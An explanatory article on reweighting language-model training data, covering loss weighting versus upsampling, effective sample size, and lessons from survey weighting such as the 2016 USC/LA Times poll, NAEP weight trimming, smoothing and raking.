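# Reweighting training data to shape model values, and why extreme weights are unstable

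## How weighting works and what a large weight costs

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a large collection of examples. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, in many small steps to lower its average loss, where the loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. A developer can change what the model learns by making some examples count more than others in this average. That includes its values, in the loose sense of what it will help with, what it refuses and whose interests it favours. For instance, a developer might count text that contains honest advice double and leave out text that praises cruelty by giving it a weight of zero.

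Survey statisticians have weighted data for decades, but for a different reason. The people who answer a poll rarely resemble the whole population, so statisticians count some answers more than others. They found that a few very large weights can make a result depend on a handful of respondents. The same can happen in machine learning, although the survey arithmetic only partly applies.

### The weighted loss

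Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, and let $w_i$ be that example's weight. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

When every weight is 1, $L$ is the ordinary average. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves $L$ unchanged.

One kind of weight, the importance weight, has a precise justification. It is used when a developer has data from one distribution and wants a model suited to another. An example's importance weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, use the version for groups, which divides a group's share of the population by its share of the sample. A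 group that makes up 60% of the population and 10% of the data gets a weight of 6, while the other 40% of the population, which makes up 90% of the data, gets about 0.44. The weighted loss then equals the loss the developer would have measured on the target population, provided every group in the target appears in the data, a requirement called coverage.

There are three usual ways to apply a weight. Loss weighting multiplies an example's loss by $w_i$, as in the formula. Upsampling gives a kind of text a larger share of training, by repeating it or by adding new text of the same kind. Filtering removes examples. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) combines filtering and repetition in one scheme, in which a selection rule gives each example a whole number: 0 to remove it, 1 to keep it, and a higher number to repeat it. Filtering out an example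 has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but it also saves the computation.

### Equal on average, different in practice

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that doubling an example's loss (loss weighting) is equivalent to adding a second copy of it to the data (upsampling), as long as each training step uses the entire dataset. Real training uses a small random batch at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent. The gradient, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss, is then only an estimate. Both methods give the same gradient on average, but for a rare kind of example the estimates vary more under loss weighting, because the example still appears rarely and changes the parameters a lot when it does. Upsampling spreads the same average effect over many updates of ordinary size.

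A large weight can make a training step overshoot. In *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) argued that an example with weight $h$ should act like $h$ copies of itself, and pointed out that multiplying the gradient by $h$ does not achieve this. Suppose a simple model has a squared-error loss, and one ordinary step removes a tenth of its error on some example. A hundred steps in a row leave $0.9^{100}$ of the error, which is almost none. A single step with the gradient multiplied by 100 moves the model ten times the distance to the right answer, so it overshoots and ends up with an error nine times as large as before. The hundred small steps avoid this because each gradient is computed from the error left by the previous step.

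They fixed this with a formula for the combined effect of very many tiny steps, which approaches the right answer without overshooting it. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) later provided a better worst-case guarantee than that of plain gradient descent. Both results concern linear models, so they explain the problem in large neural networks but don't fix it.

An and colleagues show how overshooting can move a model to the worse answer, using a toy problem with a single parameter, $\theta$, and two groups. One group's loss is lowest at $-1$, the other's at $+1$, and each group's loss is flat on the other's side of zero. With the shares given above, the $-1$ group is 40% of the population but 90% of the data, and the $+1$ group is 60% of the population but 10% of the data, so $+1$ is the better answer but its examples are scarce. With loss weighting and a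 learning rate (the multiplier on each step) of 0.5, a scarce example moves the parameter by $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ times its distance from $+1$, so it lands twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five scarce examples in a row move the parameter to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then $-2.2$. There the scarce group's loss is flat, so only the plentiful group's examples move the parameter, and they bring it to $-1$, where it stays. If the developer instead resamples so that the scarce group supplies 60% of the draws at weight 1, each of those draws halves the distance to $+1$ and the run is stable. A smaller learning rate does not always prevent the problem. In a second toy problem, An and colleagues used 0.12, and the reweighted run still left the better minimum.

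These one-parameter problems were designed to show the effect, and the large batches used in real training reduce it by averaging a heavily weighted example with many lightly weighted ones. But Li and colleagues measured the same difference in noise in a working translation system, which they trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and only 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. The variance in gradient size between batches was 2.25 under loss weighting and 0.62 under upsampling. Upsampling also learned faster at every setting they tried, though the two methods reached the same loss given enough steps.

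Upsampling has a drawback too, because it repeats the same text. Li and colleagues also trained language models on four languages, including English, with 2,733 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and Swahili, with 1 billion. In one setting, they drew from each language in proportion to the fifth root of its size, which raised Swahili from 0.03% of the draws to about 9%. Matching that effect without new Swahili text would take either a loss weight of about 274 on each Swahili token, against 0.49 on each English token, or about 274 passes over the Swahili text in a training run with as many tokens as the whole corpus.

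Upsampling helped Swahili in these experiments, lowering its loss from 4.09 to 3.12, but the loss on English rose from 2.67 to 2.91. In translation, strong upsampling made the model overfit Romanian before the other language in the pair had finished improving. The model fitted the Romanian training sentences but did worse on new ones. Li and colleagues got a better compromise by upsampling heavily for the first half of training and then returning to natural proportions, which brought the loss to 2.94 on Swahili and 2.75 on English.

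*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering and resampling often sacrifice diversity, and reports that loss weighting generalises better for the same amount of computation. However, its method recalculates the weights throughout training, while some of the methods it is compared with fix the dataset beforehand, so some of the gain may come from the recalculation. The result is compatible with the earlier ones if the weights stay moderate, because loss weighting adds little noise when the weights are nearly equal.

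### Effective sample size

A survey statistician who wants the average income of a country starts from the chance each person had of entering the sample. The basic weight, as Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, describe it, is the inverse of that chance. Someone with one chance in 5,000 gets a weight of 5,000 and stands for 5,000 people. The estimate is the weighted mean

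$$\bar y_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer. This is the weighted loss again, with answers in place of losses.

What do unequal weights do to its precision? Suppose the answers are uncorrelated and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, give the short derivation: the variance of the weighted mean is $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while the plain mean of $n$ equally weighted answers has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of answers gives the effective sample size,

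$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The ratio $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ is the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. It works out to $1+\mathrm{cv}^2$, where cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*.

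Moderate weights reduce precision only a little. Kalton and colleagues consider a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other, and a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each. To estimate the national average, each interview in the larger region must count four times as much as one in the smaller region. The design effect is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews give about the same precision as 1,471 equally weighted ones.

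Larger ratios reduce the effective sample size much more. If 990 of 1,000 training examples have weight 1 and the other 10 have weight 100, the weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so the effective sample size is $1{,}990^2/100{,}990$, or about 39. The table repeats the calculation for other weights on the same ten examples.

| Weight of each of the ten | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size | Design effect |
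|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 39 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 12 | 82.8 |

As the weight grows further, the effective sample size falls towards ten, the number of heavy examples, and an error in any one of them has more effect. A single mislabelled example among the ten carries 5% of the total weight when each of the ten has a weight of 100, and under 1% when each has a weight of 10. Capping the weights at 10, which survey statisticians call trimming, restores most of the precision, but the ten examples then supply 9% of the average instead of the intended half.

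### What the number means for a neural network

Kish's formula assumes what statisticians call haphazard weights, meaning weights unrelated to the answers. When the weights are related to the answers, the formula can overstate or understate how much weighting increases the variance. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, showed that weighting can even lower the variance. For example, if young and old people differ on a survey's topic and too many young people respond by chance, weighting the age groups back to their proper sizes removes the effect of that imbalance from the estimate. Kish's formula would reflect only the unevenness of the weights.

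An unweighted estimate can be precise and still be wrong. Haziza and Beaumont drew 10,000 simulated samples of 50 from a population of 1,000, with unequal chances of selection. When the correlation between those chances and the quantity of interest was 0.5, the weighted estimate had nearly five times the variance of the unweighted one. But at that correlation and above, the weighted estimate had the smaller total error, because the unweighted one was so biased.

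The assumption generally fails for neural networks because developers choose weights based on the content the model will learn from, such as by giving harmful text less weight. Haziza and Beaumont note that survey statisticians construct weights without looking at the answers. A trained network is also not an average of its examples, and its final state depends on the path that training took. An effective sample size of 39 therefore does not mean that the model learns as if from 39 examples. It still learns grammar and facts from the other 990.

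Kish's design effect appears in Li and colleagues' proof that loss weighting is noisier than upsampling. The extra noise in the proof is measured by the average squared weight when the weights average 1, which is the same quantity as the design effect. For the four-language corpus it is about 30. Even here the figure is approximate, because the proof treats the typical size of the gradient as the same in every language, much as Kish's formula treats the variance of the answers as the same for everyone. The effective sample size is best read as a warning sign. It takes very little compute to calculate before training, and a very low value is a reason to check whether the few examples that carry most of the weight deserve it.

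### Who chooses the target

The deeper difference between the two fields is the target of the weights. A survey statistician weights data to match a real population, which has a true average income even if nobody knows it, and can adjust the weights to match census totals (calibration, in the survey sense). A developer who shapes a model's values weights data towards a target that somebody chose, such as text that a company considers honest or harmless, and has no census of such text to adjust the weights against. Albalak and colleagues observe that the targets of data selection range from the well defined, such as a particular language, to the quite ambiguous, such as "high-quality" data.

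Trimming large weights in a survey biases the estimate away from a true figure. In value shaping, the developer chose the weights, so whether trimming them does harm depends on how the model then behaves. The developer also has more freedom than a survey statistician, who has little choice but to use a weight of ten when a group answers a poll at a tenth of the expected rate. A developer who has given a set of documents a weight of 100 can often reduce it to 10 or commission more documents.

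How clear the target is also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the main stage, the model learns from an enormous and varied body of text, much of it from the web. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgments of which answer is better. Albalak and colleagues find that the target is much less defined in pretraining a general-purpose model than in training for a specific task. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists reweighting among the main ways to improve a language model's data, alongside selecting and augmenting it. In pretraining, a weight is usually the share of the mixture given to a whole category of text. Post-training uses far less data, so a single example with the same weight makes up a much larger share of the total.

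## One respondent in a 2016 election poll, and the capping of large weights

The USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times Daybreak poll, which published new results every day, was the only major national poll that consistently showed Donald Trump leading Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US presidential race. On October 12, Nate Cohn of the New York Times reported that one panelist was part of the reason. He was a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who was sure he would vote for Trump. In some editions of the poll, his weight was 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest. FlowingData's *How one man shifts national polls* (2016) quotes Cohn's estimate that this man, one of about 3,000 panelists, could improve Trump's margin by a point.

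### How a weight of 30 arises

If a group makes up 1% of the population but only one of 3,000 respondents, that person gets a weight of $0.01 \div (1/3{,}000) = 30$. Broad groups such as men or the over-65s rarely produce such large weights, because any large sample contains plenty of them. But the USC pollsters also weighted to much smaller groups, such as young minority voters. They did so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, because polls often have too few of these voters and some polls had gone wrong in 2012 by failing to represent the population's diversity.

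The pollsters also weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012. They set the share who had not voted at 48%, including those who had been too young, and divided the rest according to the actual result. When a pollster adjusts for several characteristics in turn, a procedure called raking, the adjustments multiply. For example, a factor of 10 for age, sex and race and a factor of 3 for not having voted would give a weight of 30. The 19-year-old had been too young to vote in 2012, so he belonged to a scarce group for past vote as well as for age, sex and race.

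Weighting by recalled vote carries a different risk, because some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. Suppose a sample of 100 voters contains 52 who chose Barack Obama in 2012 and 48 who chose Mitt Romney, exactly as in the population, but four of the Romney voters say they chose Obama. The pollster sees 56 and 44, and adjusts them to 52 and 48 with weights of 0.93 and 1.09. The real Obama voters now make up only 48% of the weighted sample, so the weighting has made an accurate sample too Republican. The effective sample size is still above 99 because it measures only how unequal the weights are, and this error comes from the misreported votes used to set them.

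### The same person every week

An ordinary poll draws new people each time. A heavily weighted young Black man in one edition might support Trump, but most of those in later editions would support Clinton, so the errors would tend to cancel. The USC poll was a panel that questioned the same people repeatedly. Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll* describes how the researchers recruited more than 3,000 participants from a larger study, questioned about 400 of them a day and published a weighted average of the last seven days. Cohn, in a passage reproduced by the political website Hot Air (2016), called it terrible luck that the person with the largest weight was unlike most of the group he represented and remained in the panel.

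A panel also has an advantage: because the people stay the same, a change in the result is less likely to come from a change in who felt like answering. Wang (2016), in *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll*, valued the poll for this reason, while doubting that Trump had ever been ahead. But the advantage shrinks if someone with a very large weight answers only in some weeks. The Illinois man last took part on October 4. Cohn, quoted in Boffo Socko's *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages*, noted that Clinton led for the first time in a month once the man had dropped out of the seven-day window. The newspaper reported that Trump's standing had been falling steadily all week, so the man's absence may explain only part of the change.

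A training set is more like a panel than a series of fresh polls. A developer who trains a model on the same documents several times repeats any errors in the heavily weighted ones, so those errors do not cancel out.

### What 1% of the weight can do

If the average weight is 1, a weight of 30 among 3,000 people is 1% of the total weight. If the man is certain to vote for Trump and everyone else is evenly divided, including him turns a tie into a one-point lead for Trump, which agrees with Cohn's estimate.

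He reduced the poll's precision by more than his share of the total weight suggests. If everyone else had a weight of 1, the weights would add up to 3,029 and their squares to 3,899, so the effective sample size would be $3{,}029^2/3{,}899$, or about 2,350. His weight alone would have had the same effect as losing about 650 interviews. The true effective sample size must have been even lower, because the other weights also varied.

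His effect on the estimate for Black voters was much greater. If Black voters made up 12% of the weighted sample, he alone accounted for about a twelfth of their weight, so the poll would show about 8% of them supporting Trump even if no other Black respondent did. This is how one respondent could lift Trump into double digits in that group.

### The newspaper's reply

The Los Angeles Times replied to Cohn the next day. It accepted that the man had a measurable effect but said it was often less than a point. It also pointed to another heavily weighted young Black man on the panel, a strong Clinton supporter who raised Clinton's figure whenever he took part. The newspaper added that the poll's margin of error widened when the results jumped, so readers should not have taken the jump seriously. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, made the same point about the chart of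 Black voters, where the confidence interval was some 30 percentage points wide. His comments appear in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016).

The second man is a weaker defence than he seems. If he also had a weight of 30, the two men would cancel out in the average when both answered, but the effective sample size would fall further, from about 2,350 to about 1,950. In a week when only one of them answered, the margin between the candidates would move by a point. The wider margin of error accurately described the noise, but as Gelman replied, Cohn also complained that the poll consistently leaned towards Trump, and a wide interval does not correct that.

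The newspaper had a stronger case against the headline of Cohn's article, which said that the man was distorting national polling averages. StatsChat's *Weighting surveys* (2016) also described the effect on the averages as exaggerated. In an equally weighted average of ten polls, a one-point shift in one poll moves the average by a tenth of a point.

### Reweighting the poll, and the final result

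USC let anyone who registered download the individual answers, so outsiders could try other weights. The economist Ernie Tedeschi dropped the weighting by recalled vote, took the population figures from Census data and changed several other details, including the source for household income. His version came out close to the average of other polls. He did not cap the large weights, so the Illinois man's weight stayed large. The Los Angeles Times removed only the recalled-vote weighting, which usually moved the result by one to two points and turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead in three of the poll's 14 weeks. The choice of weighting variables therefore mattered more than the one panelist.

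The poll estimated the national popular vote, and its final forecast had Trump winning by 3 points. Clinton won by 2, so the poll missed the margin by 5 points. Trump still became president because the Electoral College decides the election state by state, and this made the poll look more accurate than it was. According to Kapteyn, leaving out the Illinois man would have moved the estimate by less than one point.

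USC explained the error by saying that its panel had too many rural people. Jill Darling, the survey director, told Data Skeptic that pollsters do not usually weight by how urban a person's area is, and that doing so would have put Clinton ahead by almost 2 points. Tedeschi's changes gave about the same answer without that adjustment. Darling said that correcting for rural areas and also dropping recalled vote from the weighting would have overstated Clinton's lead, so the two repairs cannot both be fully right. Tedeschi admitted that he might have reached the right answer by accident, since anyone can find weights that fit a known result. A developer who adjusts weights until a model passes a particular test runs the same risk.

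### Trimming in the US school assessment

USC could have capped its weights, but Kapteyn explained that the researchers chose not to because they wanted the whole sample to represent young people and African Americans properly. They accepted more noise in return for what he called an unbiased estimate. Gelman disputed the word "unbiased". Weighting removes bias only if the people who answer in each group are like those who don't, and nobody can guarantee that.

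Many large surveys trim their weights. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) publishes the weighting rules for one of them, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. Statisticians base each student's weight on the chance of selection, then raise it to make up for schools and students that did not take part.

NAEP's statisticians try to prevent extreme weights before they trim any. According to the program's 2022 documentation, they adjust the weights for absent students within groups of similar students, and merge any group that has fewer than 20 participants or would need an adjustment factor above 2. Under such a rule, the USC pollsters would have had to combine their one or two young Black men with another group, such as somewhat older Black men.

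Some large weights still occur, often because of bad records. NAEP selects schools with a chance proportional to their listed enrolment. Suppose a school has 100 fourth-graders but the list shows 20. Its chance of selection is then a fifth of what it should have been, so its weight is five times the "ideal" weight that a correct list would have given it. The statisticians reduce any such weight above three times the ideal to exactly three times the ideal.

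For students they use the median. They sort students into trimming groups, find the median weight in each group and apply the rule

$$w_i^{\text{trimmed}}=\min\left(w_i,\; M\times\text{median}\right),$$

where $M$ is normally 3.5. If the median is 60, the cap is 210, and a student with a weight of 300 drops to 210. Separate groups are necessary because some weights are large by design. Where a survey deliberately interviews extra members of a minority, everyone else has a larger weight, and a single cap for the whole sample would cut weights that nobody had got wrong.

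The multiple is a convention. NCES's *Trimming of Student Weights for the Main Study* gives 4.5 for the 2002 assessment. In 2022 the statisticians began with 3.5 for private schools, found that it trimmed too many students and raised it to 4.5. Trimming reduced the weights of only 35 out of about 483,700 students in 2022 and, according to NCES's *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment*, 149 out of about 826,000 in 2017.

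Surveys differ in how they handle the weight that trimming removes. In NAEP's 2022 formulas for students, it is lost, because a student's final weight is a product of several factors and none of them passes the excess to other students. Older NAEP procedures raised the other weights to restore the original total. A standard function in the statistical language R does this too, according to R Documentation's *Trim sampling weights*. The difference matters for a total, such as the number of children who can read at a certain level, because lost weight makes the population look smaller. It matters little for an average or a weighted training loss, because the other weights' shares of the total rise either way.

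Which people gain the trimmed weight matters more. Had USC cut the Illinois man's weight from 30 to 5 and spread the other 25 over the rest of the panel, each of the other panelists would have gained less than a hundredth, but his group would have fallen from 1% of the weighted sample to about 0.17%. The pollsters could not have avoided this by adjusting the trimmed weights back to the population totals, because if he were the only member of his group, the adjustment would have restored his weight to 30. Kapteyn had this difficulty in mind when he said that a trimmed sample may be impossible to balance.

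### When a cap helps and when it hurts

Statisticians judge a cap by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions of the survey. It has two parts:

$$\text{MSE}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all repetitions, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. Trimming usually reduces variance and adds bias.

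A simplified version of the USC poll shows that a cap can either reduce or increase the error. Suppose that one respondent represents a group that is 1% of the population, that the other 2,999 have equal weights, and that 45% of the population outside the group supports Trump. Without a cap, the one respondent has a weight of 30. With a cap of 5, the remaining 25 is spread over the other respondents. The table gives the errors in squared percentage points for three possible levels of Trump support in the group.

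| Support in the group | MSE without a cap | Variance with the cap | Squared bias with the cap | MSE with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

If the group thinks much like everyone else, the cap cuts the error by a fifth, because underrepresenting the group loses little. If nearly all its members oppose Trump, the cap makes the estimate worse, because one respondent almost always represents the group well and reducing his weight removes accurate information. If 10% of the group supports Trump, which is the case most like the real one, the two effects almost cancel. The cap would have helped in 2016, when the respondent happened to be a Trump supporter, but nine times out of ten the respondent would not have been one, and the cap would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

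The balance also depends on how many samples the pollster draws. An average of ten fresh polls has a tenth of the variance of one poll but the same bias. In the middle row, the uncapped error falls to 0.09 and the capped error only to about 0.17, so capping nearly doubles the error. Polling a fixed panel repeatedly does not reduce the noise from the original choice of people, so the case for capping is stronger there than in a series of separate polls.

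Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tested trimming on data where they knew the right answer. They took 72,516 US census tracts (small areas used for counting people) and drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 tracts each. More populous tracts had a higher chance of selection, so less populous tracts had larger weights. The average weight was about 73, but the largest in any sample was 12,864. The worst sample had a design effect of 23.75, so its 1,000 tracts gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 42.

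They applied four different caps, none of which changed more than a dozen weights in a sample. The caps reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 10% for the number of unemployed people, which had little relation to the weights, and by 2% to 4% for median income and house values. But for the number of people aged 45 to 64, the mean squared error rose by 203% to 299%. Small tracts have few people of that age but large weights, while populous tracts have many but small weights. These differences balance out, which makes the uncapped estimate very precise. Capping the small tracts' weights upset that balance and introduced a bias. The bias was under 1%, but it was large compared with the tiny variance, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number in only 83% to 90% of samples.

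Weighting documents by the values they express is similar to that last case, so capping the weights changes both the noise and the average lesson in the training data.

### Choosing the cap

In 1988 and 1990, the survey statistician Frank Potter reviewed the ways of choosing a cap, and later surveys have used his methods or simpler ones. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke compare the most common of these in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*. The table also includes a simple percentile rule.

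| Method | Where the cap lies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple | Usually 3 to 4 times the median or mean weight | Takes no account of how spread out the weights are |
| Percentile | For example, the 99th percentile of the weights | Always trims the same share of cases, extreme or not |
| Interquartile range | The median plus 4 or 5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles | May leave large weights alone when all the weights are uneven |
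| Contribution to entropy (Potter) | The square root of 10 times the average squared weight | One huge weight raises the cap |
| Weight distribution (Potter) | A weight that a fitted curve would exceed only 1% of the time | Depends on the curve, and a huge weight distorts the fit |
| Estimated error (Potter) | The cap with the lowest estimated mean squared error | Needs the answers, and differs from question to question |

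The percentile rule is easy to apply, but it trims the same share of weights however spread out they are. At the 99th percentile it would have trimmed the weights of about 4,800 students in the 2022 NAEP samples, where the median rule trimmed 35. The interquartile rule adapts better to the data. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues compare two sets of weights, both with a median of 14 and a maximum of 45. The interquartile range is 21 in the first set and 6.5 in the second. A cap at three times the median is 42 and trims the largest weight in both. A cap at the median plus three times the interquartile range is 77 in the first set and 33.5 in the second, so it trims the weight of 45 only in the second set, where a weight that large is unusual.

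Potter's entropy method limits how much any one weight can contribute to the total of squared weights, and therefore to the design effect. In the simplified USC poll, the average squared weight is 1.30, so the first cap is $\sqrt{10\times1.30}$, or about 3.6. Trimming lowers the average squared weight and therefore the cap, which settles at about 3.2 when the calculation is repeated. The repetition is important because when Potter and Zheng calculated the cap only once per sample, it came out at 1,312 in the sample with the largest weight, five times its usual level. The caps based on quartiles hardly changed from one sample to the next.

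Cutting one very large weight may improve precision only slightly. *New on SSC wgtdistrim*, which announces a program for Potter's weight-distribution method, includes an example with 10,337 respondents. The program cuts the largest weight from 79,634 to 37,307 and leaves the average weight unchanged. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size rises only from about 7,300 to 7,480, because most of the unevenness comes from the many people with moderately large weights.

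The estimated-error method is the only one in the table that tries to measure whether trimming reduces total error. It tries several caps, estimates the bias and variance of each, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. The bias is hard to estimate because the only available comparison is usually the untrimmed estimate, which may itself be wrong. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, warn that a badly chosen cap can leave a larger error than no cap. They are particularly critical of statistical agencies' common practice of cutting an influential case's weight to 1, so that the case represents only itself. A weight between 1 and the original generally works better.

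The choice of capping method may not matter when the weights are only moderately uneven. For an international test of adult skills, Van de Kerckhove and colleagues set the cap at 3.5 times the median weight multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which makes the cap more lenient in countries with more uneven weights. They compared this rule with a fixed multiple, an interquartile rule and no trimming in 11 countries. The average numeracy score changed by less than 0.1 from around 250, and its standard error changed by less than 5%. But even the most uneven of these countries had a design effect of only about 1.4, and the statisticians had already set aside three countries with extraordinary variation because the rule would have trimmed too many people. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the choice matters when weights are extreme.

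### Smoothing instead of cutting

Weight smoothing replaces the cap with a statistical model of how groups differ. *Prevalence and Trend Estimation from Observational Data with Highly Variable Post-Stratification Weights* (Vandendijck, Faes and Hens, 2016) applies it to an online flu survey in Flanders, whose 4,551 volunteers had a very different age distribution from the population's. Weighting them by five-year age groups gave weights from 0.46 to 35.70, the largest of which was higher than the Illinois man's.

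The model treats the true averages of the groups as varying around a common value. In its simplest form, for numerical answers, the estimate for group $h$ is

$$\hat\mu_h=\lambda_h\,\bar y_h+(1-\lambda_h)\,\mu,\qquad \lambda_h=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_h},$$

where $\bar y_h$ is the average answer of the group's $n_h$ respondents, $\mu$ is the common value, $\tau$ is the typical difference between groups and $\sigma$ is the typical difference between people in the same group. The statistician then combines the group estimates according to the groups' true shares of the population. If groups do not differ at all, $\tau$ is zero and the result is the unweighted average. If they differ enormously, $\lambda_h$ approaches 1 and the result is the fully weighted one. The data determine where between the two the estimate should fall.

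Suppose that support for Trump typically varies by 20 points between groups and by 45 points between individuals. A group with 50 respondents has a $\lambda$ of 0.91, so its estimate comes almost entirely from its own members. A group with one respondent has a $\lambda$ of 0.16, so the model supplies most of its estimate. If that respondent's ordinary weight is 30, he affects the national figure about as much as someone with a weight of 5. But his group still counts for its full 1% of the total, whereas a cap of 5 would reduce that share.

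That is most useful when the model includes data from similar groups. Vandendijck and colleagues used data from neighbouring age groups to help estimate results for each age group. For the USC poll, Gelman proposed multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which would predict a young Black man's vote from the answers of other Black men and other young people, then weight the predictions by each group's share of the electorate. The Illinois man would still have influenced the result, but far less.

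Smoothing takes more work than capping. The right amount of smoothing depends on the outcome, because groups that vote very differently may catch flu at nearly the same rate. Dean Eckles pointed out in a reply to Gelman's post that the analyst therefore needs a new model for each outcome, while ordinary weights can serve for all of them. A poor model also adds bias. Vandendijck and colleagues tried to limit this with an estimator that starts from the model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors on the people in the sample. If the predictions are good, the errors are small, and large weights on them affect the estimate less. With a flexible curve for age, this estimator performed consistently in all their simulations.

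None of these methods can correct for a difference that the statistician has left out. Gelman acknowledged that MRP gives the wrong answer if a sample has too many Trump supporters for its demographic make-up. USC found after the election that its panel had too many rural people. No cap on the weights would have corrected this, and a smoothing model could have done so only if it had included where people lived.

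## Matching known totals, and the vaccine surveys of 2021

Raking, the procedure the USC pollsters used, belongs to a family of methods called calibration. A statistician starts with weights, usually based on each person's chance of selection, and with totals from a census or a register, such as the number of women in the country. Many sets of weights would reproduce those totals, and calibration picks the set that differs least from the starting weights.

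Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, wrote this as a minimisation problem. If person $i$ has starting weight $d_i$ and characteristics $x_i$, and the population totals of those characteristics are $t_x$, the new weights $w_i$ solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i G(w_i,d_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i x_i=t_x,$$

where $G$ measures how far a new weight is from the old one. Staying close matters because the starting weights give an unbiased estimate if everyone selected responds, so a small change to them adds little bias. The pair's 1992 article made the method famous, and Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal’s calibration*, report that official statisticians now apply it to almost all their surveys.

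### A raking example

Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and gives each a starting weight of 1. The pollster knows from the census that half the population is under 50 and that 40% of the population has a degree, but not how many people under 50 have one.

| | Degree | No degree | Sample total | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 and over | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
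| Sample total | 60 | 40 | 100 | |
| Known total | 40 | 60 | | 100 |

To rake the sample, the pollster first multiplies the weights of everyone under 50 by 50/40 and those of everyone older by 50/60. The age totals are now right, but graduates add up to 62.5 instead of 40. The pollster then multiplies graduates' weights by 40/62.5 and everyone else's by 60/37.5. That corrects education, but the younger group now adds up to 44 instead of 50, so the pollster adjusts age again. Each round needs a smaller correction than the last.

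| Weighted count | Under 50, degree | Under 50, no degree | 50 and over, degree | 50 and over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| After matching age | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| After matching education | 24 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| After matching age again | 27.3 | 22.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 |
| Final | 26.4 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 36.4 |
| Final weight per person | 0.88 | 2.36 | 0.45 | 1.21 |

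Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009) report in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* that raking usually settles after 3 to 10 rounds in real surveys. The effective sample size here falls from 100 to 77.

The final table matches both sets of totals, but many other tables would too. Under the census figures, people under 50 without a degree could make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of the population. Raking gives 23.6% because it preserves the relationship between age and education found in the sample. If that relationship is different in the population, the sizes of the four groups will be wrong even though every known total is right.

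### Limits on the weights

The result also depends on the distance $G$. Raking uses $G=w\log(w/d)-w+d$. The most widely used alternative, the linear method, uses $G=(w-d)^2/2d$ and can be solved directly, without rounds of correction. Suppose only 10% of the population had degrees, with the same sample of 100 people. The linear method would give the younger people without degrees a weight of 3 and the older graduates a weight of −0.33. A negative weight makes little sense for a person, and in a training loss it would reward the model for predicting a text badly. Raking keeps every weight positive, but the largest would be 4.3. Deville and Särndal proved that the two methods give nearly the same estimates in large samples, but they considered both negative and extremely large weights undesirable.

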